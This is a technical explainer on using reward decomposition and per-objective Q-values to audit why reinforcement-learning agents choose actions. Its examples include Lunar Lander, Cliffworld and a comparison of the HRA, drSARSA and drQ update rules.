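# Using decomposed value estimates to audit why an agent chose an action

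## What decomposed value estimates are and what they can answer

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. The reward is often a sum. A driving agent may earn points for progress and lose points for crashes, while its learning algorithm receives only the total. With decomposed value estimates, the agent learns a separate forecast of future reward for each objective instead of one forecast of the total.

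Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, illustrate the use of decomposed value estimates with a racing game in which a car swerves. The swerve may have brought the car closer to the goal, which raises the reward, or taken it around an obstacle and avoided a crash penalty. An ordinary agent assigns a single value to each action, and the value for swerving is higher than the value for driving straight on. This shows that the agent prefers to swerve, but not which of the two reasons explains the preference.

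### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for the racing car might consist of its position, its speed and the location of obstacles. The agent chooses an action, such as steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and returns a reward, a single number for that step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify one action or give probabilities over several.

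A reward covers one step, but the rewards from a good action may come much later. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and about 3.5 after ten steps. With γ = 1, it counts as 10 whenever it comes.

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Braking before a bend has one Q-value if a careful driver takes over afterwards and another if a reckless driver does, so readers need to know which policy a Q-value is based on. For explaining behaviour, the relevant policy is the acting policy, the rule that selects actions when the agent is in use. Many agents follow a more random rule while they explore during training, and values learned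 for that rule can differ from those for the acting policy.

A table can hold the Q-value of every action in every state if the problem is small. For larger problems, a neural network estimates the Q-values, so an auditor is nearly always reading estimates.

### Why the parts add up to the whole

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of component rewards, each of which comes from one named objective:

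R(s,a) = Σ_c w_c R_c(s,a)

Here c runs over the objectives, R_c is the component reward and w_c is a fixed weight. Each objective then has its own component value Q_c(s,a), the expected discounted sum of that one component reward after taking action a and then following the policy. The ordinary Q-value, or composite value, turns out to be the same weighted sum of the component values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the proof, which starts from the definition of Q and puts the weighted sum in place of R:

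Q(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c w_c R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_c w_c E[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_c w_c Q_c(s,a)

E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy, starting from state s and action a. The third line relies on the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on each other. The component values therefore add up exactly even if fast progress and a high risk of crashing go together on the track.

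Some invented numbers for the racing car, with both weights set to 1, show what the split adds.

| Agent | Action | Progress value | Crash value | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swerve | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| A | Drive straight | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| B | Swerve | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | Drive straight | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Agent A gives up one point of expected progress to save four points of expected crash penalty. For agent B, the expected penalty is the same either way, so it swerves only to make more progress. The two agents have identical composite values.

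The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because only the combination has to be linear. Each component reward can be any function of state and action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated control tasks, all of which already computed their reward as a sum of parts, so they only had to expose those parts.

The requirement that all component values assume the same policy is stricter. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same identity for a fixed policy, and warn that it generally fails if each component value assumes the best policy for its own objective. For example, suppose a car is approaching a fork, with ten points of one kind down the left road and ten points of another kind down the right. Ignoring the discount, each component's value for driving on to the fork is 10 if it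 assumes the car will then take the road with that component's points, so the values sum to 20. The car can take only one road, so any real policy collects at most 10. Whether an agent's component values share one policy depends on the algorithm that learned them.

Because the weights are separate from the component values, an auditor can change them and recompute the composite value without new training. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits each Q-value into the expected future amounts of several tactical features and a list of weights, so an analyst can substitute other tactical preferences and see how the ranking of a player's options changes. The policy behind those values is the behaviour recorded in the match data, and new weights do not change it. Similarly, MacGlashan and colleagues caution that reweighting an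 artificial agent's old values does not show what to expect once the agent has learned again under the new weights.

One can also split a Q-value by time. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement-learning agents, offers splits by both time and objective. For the racing car, the split by time would show an expected penalty three steps ahead, but not that the penalty is for a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues regard the two splits as complementary, but only the split by objective can determine why their car swerved.

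### From better learning to explanation

Reward decomposition was first used to help agents learn better. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. In some problems, a subagent can then work with far fewer states and actions than the whole task involves. The single-policy condition already appears in their paper. The whole agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents use Sarsa, which learns the values of the policy being followed, but not if each subagent uses Q-learning on its own reward.

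van Seijen and colleagues accepted that cost in exchange for values that are easier to learn. Their network has several heads, a head being one output of a network with several outputs, and each head estimates the value of one component reward. For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man they gave every pellet, fruit and ghost a reward function of its own. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. Speed and score were the whole point, and it did not much matter to them whether an individual head gave a true account of what the agent would go on to collect.

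Erwig, Fern and colleagues applied reward decomposition to explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). Their agent has 100 steps to gather fruit on a grid where lightning may strike and end the game. A single Q-value, they write, "compresses the knowledge about the problem into a single value". It can show that moving right is best, but not which fruit the agent is heading for or whether lightning makes the other directions worse. They therefore used nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. They used Russell and Zimdars's learning algorithm, with reward types in place of subagents. Their explanations compare two actions by the future reward of each type that the agent predicts for them. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, presented an algorithm better suited to producing accurate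 component values.

Reward decomposition is the most common way to explain an action by the reward the agent expects from it, though few papers give this kind of explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and finds ten that do, eight of which use reward decomposition.

### Four kinds of system

What a decomposition describes depends on what the auditor has been handed, and there are four common cases.

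Erwig's and Juozapaitis's agents compute a Q-value for every available action and take the action with the highest value. For this kind of agent, a decomposition describes the terms of the sum the agent used to choose the action.

Other systems have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a learned value function that helps train the actor. This suits actions that vary continuously, such as engine thrust, where there is no short list of Q-values to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues gave the critic one head for each component reward and used the weighted sum of the heads to improve the policy. Because the actor can run without the critic after training, a decomposed critic describes the forecasts that shaped the policy and is less directly connected to any single action than in the previous case.

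For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Some training methods for language models also use a critic, but it has to be about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring program or another model rates each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average rating from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same resulting number, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes.

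The reward can still have named parts. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean, gives +2 for a correct final answer and −2 for a wrong one, and +1 or −1 depending on whether the response follows a required format. In a group of four responses, one for each combination, the total rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −3, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The correct answer in the wrong format gets an advantage of about +0.45 on every token, including the tokens that broke the format. For a policy trained this way, a decomposition describes the rewards that finished responses earned during training. GRPO does not learn values for the components, so an auditor who wanted them would have to train them separately.

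The remaining case is the reward model, a network that scores a language model's response to supply the training signal and is easily mistaken for a critic. As Shen and colleagues explain, a critic estimates future value from a partly written text, whereas a reward model evaluates a complete one. Its outputs are therefore scores, not values as defined above, because there is no future value left to estimate. If a reward model has several heads, a decomposition describes how it rates the finished text on each named quality, but the language model that wrote the text is a separate network.

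### The question an auditor can put

Stated exactly, the audit question is this: which named objectives favoured this action over that one, by the agent's own estimates?

Explaining why an agent chose an action requires comparing it with an alternative. A crash value of −1 for swerving can't explain the choice without the crash value of driving straight. For agent B in the table, that value is also −1, so the crash objective did not affect its preference between the two, even though both actions carry an expected crash penalty.

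A decomposed value estimate also covers only the objectives that someone has named. If the designers of the racing game never rewarded smooth driving, no component value represents it. The estimate also doesn't show which observations the agent responded to. A large difference in the crash component, for example, doesn't reveal whether the car responded to the obstacle or to the shadow in front of it. Other techniques address that. *TalkToAgent* includes one, DeepSHAP, which estimates how much each state variable contributed to the action's value.

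Lastly, the answer is based on estimates, which MacGlashan and colleagues stress represent the agent's beliefs and not ground truth. If Agent A swerved around a harmless patch of paint on the track, "to avoid a crash" could still be the correct answer to the audit question, and the auditor would have found an error in the agent's forecasts that the composite value alone would not show. With a reward model, the audit compares two responses to the same prompt, and the estimates are those of the network that scored them.

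## Dividing the reward into named components

An audit covers only named objectives, so the first step is to list the components. Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which an agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, is a useful example because several groups have divided its reward differently. At each step the agent fires the main engine, the left side engine, or the right side engine, or does nothing.

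### The terms in Lunar Lander's reward

The simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a score for the lander's current situation:

Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

At each step the agent receives the change in Φ, minus 0.30 if the main engine fires or 0.03 if a side engine does. It receives −100 for a crash and +100 for coming to rest. The change in Φ is a shaping reward, which designers add to guide an agent toward a goal when the reward for reaching it comes late.

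Juozapaitis and colleagues divide this reward into eight components, and MacGlashan and colleagues divide it into nine. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a multi-objective version of the simulation, has four.

| Term in the code | Eight components | Nine components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | Crash | Outcome |
| Coming to rest | Landing | Landing | Outcome |
| Main engine | Main fuel | Main fuel | Main fuel |
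| Side engines | Side fuel | Side fuel | Side fuel |
| Distance | Distance | Distance | Shaping |
| Speed | Speed | Speed | Shaping |
| Tilt | Tilt | Tilt | Shaping |
| Left leg | Leg contact | Left leg | Shaping |
| Right leg | Leg contact | Right leg | Shaping |

The most important difference is in the first two rows. If crash and landing share a component, a value of 0 can mean that the agent expects to crash as often as it lands, or that it expects to hover for a long time and do neither. Separate components would show −40 and +40 in the first case and 0 and 0 in the second. Separating two terms makes sense whenever an auditor would respond differently to them, so the two legs can usually share a component unless someone suspects that the agent lands lopsidedly.

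Even terms taken from the code can have misleading names. According to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the agent also receives −100 for leaving the screen, and it receives +100 for coming to rest on or off the pad. A large "crash" value may therefore mean that the agent expects to leave the screen. One badly trained agent in Juozapaitis and colleagues' experiments ended some flights by toppling over and others by leaving the screen. Giving each ending its own component would separate them without changing the total.

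On the final step, the −100 or +100 replaces the rest of the reward, so the components add up to the real reward only if fuel and shaping count as zero on that step. For example, if the lander crashes on a step with a shaping reward of −8 and a fuel cost of 0.3, adding up all the terms gives −108.3, but the agent learned from −100.

A finer division also slows training, because the network has more quantities to predict. On a two-legged walking task with four reward components, MacGlashan and colleagues measured 174 training steps per second for the ordinary algorithm and 142 for the simplest decomposed version they recommend. On a four-legged task, the rare episodes that ended early caused large errors in the component values. They suggest that the ordinary agent may have been affected less because opposing rewards, such as forward progress and the penalty for movement, partly cancel in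 the total. A finer division also gives the reader more numbers to take in.

A reward component that is too coarse can hide which agent earned the reward. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* gives all defenders the same team-level defensive reward features at any moment, so the reward alone doesn't show which defender's action helped.

### Shaping, entropy and weights

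Shaping rewards should have their own components, separate from the goal they are meant to serve. Juozapaitis and colleagues looked at a moment near the landing pad, where they expected the agent to act mainly to avoid crashing. Instead, the speed and distance shaping rewards accounted for its choice, and the crash and landing rewards hardly mattered. They found the same at most other decision points. If shaping and landing had shared a component, the agent would have appeared to be pursuing a safe landing.

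The sizes of the rewards make this less surprising. A lander starts at the top of the screen with a distance term of about −141 and finishes a good landing with +20 for its legs, so shaping adds roughly 160 points on the way down. The landing bonus is 100, but with the discount factor of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, it is worth only about 5 points when it is 300 steps away.

Some algorithms add a reward that has nothing to do with the task. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which is common for continuous actions, gives the agent an entropy bonus for keeping its choice of action random, so that it doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. MacGlashan and colleagues give this bonus its own component, and so does *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots. Without that component, the others would not add up to the value the policy was trained to maximise. An auditor should still read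 it with caution, because MacGlashan and colleagues' agents chose actions at random during training but not during evaluation, when they no longer received the bonus that the entropy value predicts.

The remaining choice is whether each component includes its weight. In MO-Gymnasium's version, each fuel component runs from −1 to 0 per step, which leaves out the weights of 0.30 for the main engine and 0.03 for the side engines. Suppose an action leads to 40 discounted steps of main-engine use and 100 of side-engine use. The unweighted values are −40 and −100, so the side engines appear to carry the larger penalty. The weighted values are −12 and −3. An auditor should compare weighted values even if the network stores unweighted ones.

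A weight can also change while the agent is learning. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a walking agent that learned to stand still, apparently because the penalty for falling discouraged it from exploring. They then started the weight on that penalty at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training, and the agent made more forward progress early on. The definitions of the component rewards did not change. An audit of a partly trained version would need the weight used at that point.

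### Asking a language model to rewrite the reward

Reward code often computes its terms separately but returns only the total. *TalkToAgent* gives the code and a description of the system to a language model, GPT-4.1 by default. The model writes a new function that returns a list of the terms, with a short name for each. If the new code fails to run, another language-model agent suggests a correction and the first one tries again. *TalkToAgent* then simulates what the audited agent will do and records each reward along the way, so the audited agent needs no retraining.

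The researchers tried this on a simulated plant in which two pumps feed four tanks and the agent has to hold two of the water levels at set values. The reward is minus the sum of the squared error in each of the two levels and a penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. This reward is easy to divide because its formula already lists the three terms separately.

*TalkToAgent* reports no error rate for dividing the reward, only accuracy figures for other parts of the system. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of test questions. A separate test used ten requests for alternative control policies and counted how often the system failed to produce valid code. The paper also describes a language-model evaluator as checking generated rewards and policies, but the instructions printed for it mention only policies.

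A simple check is to run the old and new functions on the same recorded steps and confirm that the parts add up to the original reward. *TalkToAgent* doesn't report doing this. For Lunar Lander, the recording would have to include final steps, because a rewrite that missed the replacement rule would pass on all the others. The check can't validate the names, because the sum would still be correct if the model swapped the labels for main and side fuel.

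### Learning components from data

If only the total reward is available, an algorithm can try to discover components, but it needs a criterion for preferring one division over another. None of the criteria below refers to human concepts.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can collect separately. Let π_i be the policy that collects the most of component i, and let U_i(π_j) be the expected discounted amount of component i that an agent collects while following π_j. Leaving out some weights that stabilise training, their method maximises

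J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)

averaged over starting states. The score is high if pursuing one component brings in plenty of it and little of the others.

They illustrate this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. When they asked for two components, the method divided the grid into halves. With three, it produced the top half, the bottom left corner and the bottom right corner. With four, it produced one component per corner. So the meaning of "component 1" depends on where the rewards are and how many components someone requested. Training can also fail, as in one run that put all four corners into a single component. Grimm and Singh therefore train several divisions in their main experiments and keep the one with the best score.

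The method suits rewards that occur in different states. Under the conditions of one of Grimm and Singh's theorems, the best division assigns all the reward in each state to a single component. In Lunar Lander, the agent loses reward for using fuel and gains reward for progress on the same step, so this kind of division would put both in one component.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, train a game-playing network that predicts a probability distribution over the total return. The network builds this distribution from two or three hidden components, and training minimises

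L = L_TD − λ Σ_{i≠j} D_KL( F(s,a_i) ‖ F(s,a_j) )

L_TD is the error in predicting the total return, and a_i is the action that component i rates highest. F(s,a) is the predicted distribution of the total return after action a, and D_KL measures how much two distributions differ. The second term therefore pushes components towards rating actions with different consequences highest. Lin, Zhao and colleagues call the individual sub-rewards "arbitrary", since only their total has to match the rewards the agent receives.

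In the submarine game Seaquest, one of their components was active when the submarine shot sharks. The other was active near the surface, where the submarine both delivers rescued divers and refills its oxygen, so an auditor could not use it to tell whether the submarine surfaced for divers or for air.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, use a criterion based on what each component has to observe. Their method minimises

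L = α L_sum + β L_mini + κ L_div

L_sum is the squared difference between the actual reward and the sum of the predicted components. L_mini penalises each component for how much information about the state it uses, and L_div penalises components for using the same information. The coefficients α, β and κ weight the three terms.

They tested it on a grid game in which an agent gains 2 points for finding treasure and loses 2 for hitting a monster. The algorithm received only the total, yet it separated the two rewards almost perfectly. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster on the same step, the total was 0 and the predicted components were 1.92 and −1.84. Grimm and Singh's method could not represent this case, because each of its components is a fraction of the total reward, and any fraction of 0 is 0.

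The game suits *RD2*'s criterion well because one reward depends on the treasure's position and the other on the monster's. In Lunar Lander, crashing and landing safely depend on much the same facts about speed, tilt and contact with the ground, so the criterion gives little reason to separate them. With all of these methods, people name the components afterwards by watching when each is active, and the names can be wrong, as they can for the heads of a language-model reward model.

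### The same total allows many divisions

Knowing the total reward does not settle how to divide it. Grimm and Singh note that there is an "endless array" of possible divisions, including useless ones such as n equal shares. The effect on an explanation is easy to calculate. Take two components with weights of 1 and move some term g(s,a) from component 1 to component 2:

R_1′ = R_1 − g and R_2′ = R_2 + g

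The total reward is the same, so the composite value and the best policy are too. The component values under that policy become

Q_1′ = Q_1 − Q_g and Q_2′ = Q_2 + Q_g

where Q_g is the expected discounted sum of g. Now compare two actions, a1 and a2, and write Δ_c for the difference in component c, which is one entry in a reward difference explanation (RDX):

Δ_1′ = Δ_1 − [Q_g(s,a1) − Q_g(s,a2)]

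Δ_2′ = Δ_2 + [Q_g(s,a1) − Q_g(s,a2)]

Suppose a lander can fire its main engine or do nothing, and its designers divide the reward into two components, fuel and approach. The numbers below are invented.

| Division | Component | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fuel | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Original | Approach | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Main-engine cost moved | Fuel | −1 | −1 | 0 |
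| Main-engine cost moved | Approach | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Potential term moved | Fuel | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Potential term moved | Approach | 10 | 2 | +8 |

Under every division, the composite values are 14 for firing the engine and 10 for doing nothing, so the agent fires. In the original division, it accepts an extra fuel penalty of 4 in exchange for a better approach. The next two rows move the main engine's penalty (−5 after firing and −1 after doing nothing) into the approach component. A designer might do this to measure "efficient approach", but fuel then appears to play no part in the decision. Someone who wanted the agent to look indifferent to fuel could choose this division, and every number in the table would still be correct. An auditor therefore needs the exact definition of each component as well as its name.

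The last two rows move a potential term, which has the form

g = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state, s is the current state and s′ the next one. When the discounted terms are added up along a path, each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first:

Q_g(s,a) = E[ (γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … ] = −Φ(s)

This requires a discount factor below 1, a bounded Φ, and Φ = 0 after the episode ends. The result doesn't depend on the action.

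For example, let γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 10. One action leads to a state with Φ = 20, after which the episode ends. The two terms are 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 and 0 − 20 = −20, and their discounted sum is 8 + 0.9 × (−20) = −10. Another action leads to a state with Φ = 5, and its sum is also −5.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −10. In the table, moving this term from fuel to approach raises both fuel values by 10 and lowers both approach values by 10. The fuel values become positive, which makes no sense for a penalty, but the differences between the actions remain −4 and +8. This is another reason to explain a choice by these differences rather than by raw component values.

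Research on reward shaping has studied potential terms. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding a potential term to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this for every environment. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained with a potential term makes the same updates as one trained without it whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. Potential terms can still change how quickly an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how useful they are depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the other rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can make them more useful.

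Lunar Lander's shaping reward differs from an exact potential term because the code computes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the γ and drops the shaping reward on the final step. With the two paths above, the agent would receive 20 − 10 = 10 for one action and 5 − 10 = −5 for the other, a difference of 15 where an exact potential term gives 0. The shaping differences that Juozapaitis and colleagues observed can therefore be real preferences. If the simulator had used exact potential terms, accurate component values would have shown no shaping difference between any two actions, even if shaping had guided all of training.

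### Rewards that are not sums

All of this assumes that the components add up to the reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* that many robot tasks give a reward only for success. They obtain components by designing a new reward, which is the sum of one point for each required property, such as shape or colour, that the chosen object has.

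Dividing a reward into components that are added together can change the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 for picking up a red cube and 0 for anything else, so the reward is the product of "is red" and "is a cube". Reaching into bin A yields a red cube or a blue bowl, with equal chances. Bin B yields a red bowl or a blue cube, also with equal chances. Both bins have a 0.5 chance of red and a 0.5 chance of a cube, so the separate values for colour and shape are the same for both, and adding them would make the bins equally good. Yet bin A is worth 0.5 and bin B is worth 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the average logarithm can rank actions differently from the average reward, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. It is more accurate to keep "red cube" as one component and accept that it cannot be divided further.

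Thresholds make a reward hard to divide only when they apply to a combination of components. A fixed penalty for exceeding a speed limit can be its own component. But suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if its scores for quality and speed total at least 8, and it scores 5 and 4. If either score were zero, the agent would lose the whole reward. Crediting each component with the reward that would be lost without it therefore gives a total of 20, twice the actual reward.

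A hard constraint may add nothing to the composite value. Suppose a rule forbids any action with more than a 1% risk of a crash. The action with the highest composite value scores 12 but has a 3% risk, so the agent takes one that scores 9 and has a 0.5% risk. The component values can only show why the rejected action scored higher. An auditor would need to know which actions the rule excluded before comparing the rest. Some training methods replace the constraint with a penalty and adjust its weight during training. The reward is then a sum again, and the penalty can have its own component, with its final weight from training.

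## Training component values that match the acting policy

Once the reward has named components, the agent can learn a value for each. To explain the agent's behaviour, each value should estimate the future reward from its component under the acting policy. Several algorithms learn component values with almost the same update rule, but they differ in one detail that determines whether the values meet this condition.

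### One update and four next actions

An agent can learn values from single steps. It takes action a in state s, receives a component reward r_c for each objective and arrives in a new state s′. For each component it then makes the update

Q_c(s,a) ← r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′)

The arrow means that the old estimate moves towards the right-hand side by a fraction called the learning rate. The right-hand side is the reward just received plus the discounted value of everything that follows. To look up that value, the algorithm has to assume a next action a′, and this choice determines which policy the component value describes.

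Juozapaitis and colleagues present three algorithms in one piece of pseudocode, and the algorithms differ only in how they choose the next action, a′. Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which van Seijen and colleagues introduced, uses the action with the highest value for that component, so two components can assume different next actions. Decomposed-reward Sarsa (drSARSA), which goes back to Russell and Zimdars, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random exploratory actions. Decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ), which Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted from an earlier method for teams of agents, uses the action whose values sum highest over all components. Every component in drQ therefore assumes the same next action, the one the trained agent would choose.

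Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a fourth option, which averages Q_c(s′,a′) over all available actions. This produces the values of an agent that moves at random.

### Counting two rewards when only one is available

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a situation in which HRA chooses the wrong action. An agent can wait, take a first prize or take a second prize, and taking either prize ends the episode. Suppose the first prize is worth 10, the second 8, and γ is 0.9.

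HRA's component for the first prize values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, as if the agent will take that prize one step later. The component for the second prize likewise values waiting at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Added together, these make waiting appear to be worth 16.2, while taking the first prize is worth only 10. The agent waits, returns to the same state with the same values, and waits again, so it never collects either prize.

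The table compares the learned values of waiting under all four rules. For drSARSA, the agent picks one of the three actions at random on 10% of steps.

| Rule for a′ | First prize | Second prize | Sum for waiting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 | Wait |
| drSARSA | 8.66 | 0.25 | 8.91 | First prize |
| drQ | 9 | 0 | 9 | First prize |
| Average over actions | 4.29 | 3.43 | 7.71 | First prize |

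An agent that waited once and then acted normally would take the first prize one step late and never take the second. Only drQ's values, 9 for the first prize and 0 for the second, match this behavior. drSARSA gives the second prize a value of 0.25 because the exploring agent sometimes takes it by accident. The last rule leads to the right choice here, but its component values suggest that the agent is as likely to take the second prize as the first.

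HRA's error always goes in the same direction, because

Σ_c max_a′ Q_c(s′,a′) ≥ max_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′)

The left side uses the best next action for each component separately, while the right side uses the same action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every component, so HRA overestimates the value of states where the components have different best actions. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if this overestimate makes staying there look better than any real progress. In the example, this happens whenever γ is above 10/18, or about 0.56. Adding random moves does not fix the problem, which can occur even if the agent has no action for waiting. The agent can wander forever among several similar states without completing any goal.

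Laroche and colleagues saw this in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. With HRA's rule and γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made its play nearly optimal, but at that setting a reward ten steps away is worth only about 0.0001 of its full value. When they added random noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect distant fruit. An agent with drQ's rule and γ = 0.9 played nearly as well as the γ = 0.4 HRA agent without noise, and it did better with noise, even when the drQ agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

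Van Seijen and colleagues were aware of the problem, and their record-setting Ms. Pac-Man agent used the random-movement values. These values do sum correctly, but to the value of an agent that moves at random, which often runs into ghosts. When few pellets were left, the ghost values outweighed the others and the trained agent had trouble finishing levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the values of the point-scoring objects, which improved the agent's play but made its component values an even worse forecast of its score.

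Exploration causes a milder version of the same distortion in drSARSA. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff edge, where falling gives a reward of −10, and on 10% of steps it moves in one of four directions at random. Its probability of stepping off the edge is 0.025 per step, or about 22% over the whole walk. Ignoring the discount, its cliff value is about −2.2. With exploration switched off, it never falls, so the correct value is 0. Users noticed something like this "paranoia" in one SARSA-trained agent. Exploring less during training would shrink the error, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an explanation also needs accurate values for actions the agent doesn't normally take, which the agent can learn only by trying those actions.

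### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three algorithms on Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true component values. The rewards are −10 for a cliff, 10 for gold bars, and 1 and 15 for the two treasures. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The paper lists the monster's reward as −20 in the text but −2 in the map's caption. The best route avoids the monster either way, but reproducing the true values requires knowing which number the experiment used.

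The comparison used versions of the algorithms that replace the table of values with a neural network. The version of drQ is called drDQN, after the deep Q-network (DQN) on which it is based. It stores past steps in a memory and trains on random batches of them. It also keeps an older copy of the network, which supplies the values on the right-hand side of the update so that the target doesn't shift with every change to the network. For each stored step, drDQN finds the action a⁺ with the highest sum in the older copy, and then reduces

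( r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺; θ′_c) − Q_c(s,a; θ_c) )²

for every component, where θ_c stands for the current network parameters and θ′_c for the older ones. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r_c. The deep versions of drSARSA and HRA differ only in a⁺. For drSARSA, the algorithm draws it from the exploring policy at s′ instead of using the action recorded in memory.

At each stage of training, the researchers calculated the true component values of the policy the agent would follow without exploration, then measured the average absolute error of the learned values. The errors of drDQN and deep drSARSA fell almost to zero, and both learned the best route. HRA's errors stayed large, and it failed the task.

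The exploration effect was therefore small in this experiment, but averaging over the whole grid could hide larger errors in the few cells beside a cliff.

HRA's agent reached the cell directly below the large treasure, then repeatedly moved right into a wall until time ran out. The component values explain why. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for every direction, because its treasure component's values were computed as if the agent would go up on the next step. Its gold component also predicted some gold after any move except up, because going up ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step reduces its discounted value by only 0.15 points, so even a small gold prediction was enough to keep the agent at the wall.

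### Crashing on purpose in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, drDQN and deep drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse and its lander toppled over or left the screen. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared doing nothing with firing the main engine at a moment before a crash. HRA's component values favoured doing nothing because that avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. They concluded that the agent ended its flights early to escape these penalties.

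The crash penalty of 100 may not prevent this because of how HRA updates each component. It updates the crash component as if, after one step of doing nothing, the lander will do whatever best avoids a crash, so waiting barely lowers that component's value if there is still time to recover. It updates the fuel component as if the lander will never fire an engine again after the current step, so firing now incurs a fuel penalty and waiting appears to incur none. Waiting therefore looks better at each step until it is too late to recover.

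Some of HRA's values were also plainly wrong. The researchers found huge positive values for components they expected to be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced these to Adam, the routine that adjusted the network's parameters. Its changing step sizes could produce small positive values early in training, which the value update then amplified by using them in its own targets.

Researchers have continued to use HRA for explanations. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents for a highway simulation and for Pac-Man, updating each head individually. They regard the component values as faithful to the agent's decision model, which is right in the sense that the agent adds up these values to choose an action. The values also correctly describe an HRA agent that waits because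 it expects both prizes. But they can badly mislead a reader who takes them as a forecast of what the agent will collect.

### Why drQ's component values settle

If we add up drQ's targets for all components, the result is

Σ_c [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) ] = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

because a⁺ is by definition the action with the highest sum. The right-hand side is the target of ordinary Q-learning. The composite value therefore converges to the optimal one under the usual conditions: the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink slowly enough for it to keep learning but fast enough for random errors to average out.

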